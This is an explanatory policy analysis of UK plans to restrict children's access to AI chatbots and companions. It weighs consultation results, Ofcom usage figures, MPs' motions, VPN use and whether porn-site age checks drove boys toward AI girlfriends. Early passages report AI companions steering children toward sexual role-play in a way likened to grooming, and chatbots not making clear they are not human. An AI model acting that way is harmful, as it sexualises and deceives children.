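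Supporters of an age limit on chatbots point to the bots' sexual content and emotional pull on children. The Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child abuse images online, told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that an AI companion steering a child towards sex can resemble a groomer. In an account from the NSPCC, a 13-year-old girl said that sexual role-play with an app's characters felt more real than the more explicit things she had seen online.

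MPs have raised similar concerns. In February 2026, 39 of them signed *Artificial Intelligence chatbots* (2026), an early day motion, which lets MPs record a view but rarely leads to a debate. They objected that chatbots do not have to tell users clearly and repeatedly that they are not human. In June, 40 MPs signed a second motion, *Risk of AI chatbots to children* (2026), which argues that children struggle to tell chatbots from people.

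In the consultation, 95% of responses from parents and 74% of those from 16- to 21-year-olds favoured limits on what chatbots can do. These figures may not reflect wider public opinion, because people chose whether to respond. Answers to the earlier question about the benefits of social media showed how far such respondents can differ from other parents. The young people were also older than almost all the boys in the survey.

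Opponents of a broad ban worry most about children who have nobody else to talk to. Some respondents told the government that children valued chatbots as an easy way to discuss their feelings without being judged. A ban would take away that outlet without giving lonely boys anyone else to talk to. Trials have not shown that AI companions reduce loneliness for long, so these boys might lose less than they expect, but nobody has tested the long-term effect on boys of this age.

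New Ofcom figures suggest how many children a complete ban would affect. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and more than half of the children who used chatbots did so for homework or hobbies. Only 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or to have someone to talk to. Ofcom published a separate discussion paper on companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the same month.

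Ofcom's 81% figure counts children's own use and is well above Common Sense Media's 67% for American children, so the Male Allies UK survey's claim that 85% of British boys have talked to a chatbot may be close to the truth. Ofcom's 9% figure for company makes the survey's claim about AI partners less plausible. An AI partner is a form of company, so the share of children who have one should be lower than 9%, unless many of them hid it or thought of it as something else.

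The government's plan avoids much of the objection about lonely children because it would block only sexual features, so a boy could still tell ChatGPT about his day. An age limit could still push children to other apps, and the companies most willing to ignore the limit may also be the least careful about what their characters say. But a limit can reduce use even if some boys evade it. In the Internet Matters research, about two-thirds of children did not report ever getting past an age check.

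Some boys might use a virtual private network (VPN), which can make them appear to be in another country. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, government research found that more than a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one. The government has decided not to ban VPNs or set an age limit for them, partly because children use them mostly to protect their privacy.

Male Allies UK seems to have had little influence on this debate. IBTimes UK asked in a headline about the 2025 survey whether a British ban was "on the horizon", but no debate in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, appears to name the organisation. The chatbot chapters of the government's June and July documents don't cite it either, and rely instead on Ofcom, Common Sense Media, Internet Matters and other groups. One of the 600 organisations that responded to the consultation may still have quoted the survey.

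### Whether age checks pushed boys towards AI

Nearly half of the boys in the survey think that AI use is growing because other options are no longer available, such as adult websites that now check ages. This is plausible given the timing, since pornography sites have been legally required to use highly effective age checks from 25 July 2025, six months before the survey.

But the boys were giving an opinion about other people's motives. A boy who had never used an adult site or a companion app could agree with the statement because it sounded sensible. The result does not show how many boys an age check had turned away, or how many of those boys then tried an AI girlfriend.

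Male Allies UK's earlier research is also evidence against age checks being the main cause. The organisation reported that talk of AI companions rose during the 2024/25 school year, which ended at about the time the checks began, so something else must have started the rise. Better chatbots and heavy advertising are obvious possibilities. The checks could still have sped it up later.

Boys who wanted pornography could also use a fake birth date, a VPN or a site that ignored the law. A companion app that generates pornographic pictures must check ages too, so it can attract boys turned away from adult sites only if its checks are weaker. Ofcom is investigating whether this is the case at Novi.

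Researchers could test the claim by comparing visits to companion apps before and after July 2025, in Britain and in a similar country that had no new age checks. If visits rose by 50% in Britain and 40% in the other country, the checks could explain about ten percentage points of the British increase. But traffic data usually doesn't show which visitors are children, and it may count a British boy using a VPN as a visitor from abroad.

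A better survey would ask the same boys about their use of adult sites and companion apps before and after a new restriction. It is too late to do this for the 2025 checks, but researchers could do it for the social media ban. From spring 2027, under-16s are due to lose access to services such as TikTok and Snapchat but keep access to general chatbots. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology already plans to study the ban's effects using surveys and data on young people's time online. If researchers ask boys about AI companions before the ban starts, they can find out whether those who lose social media spend more time with chatbots.
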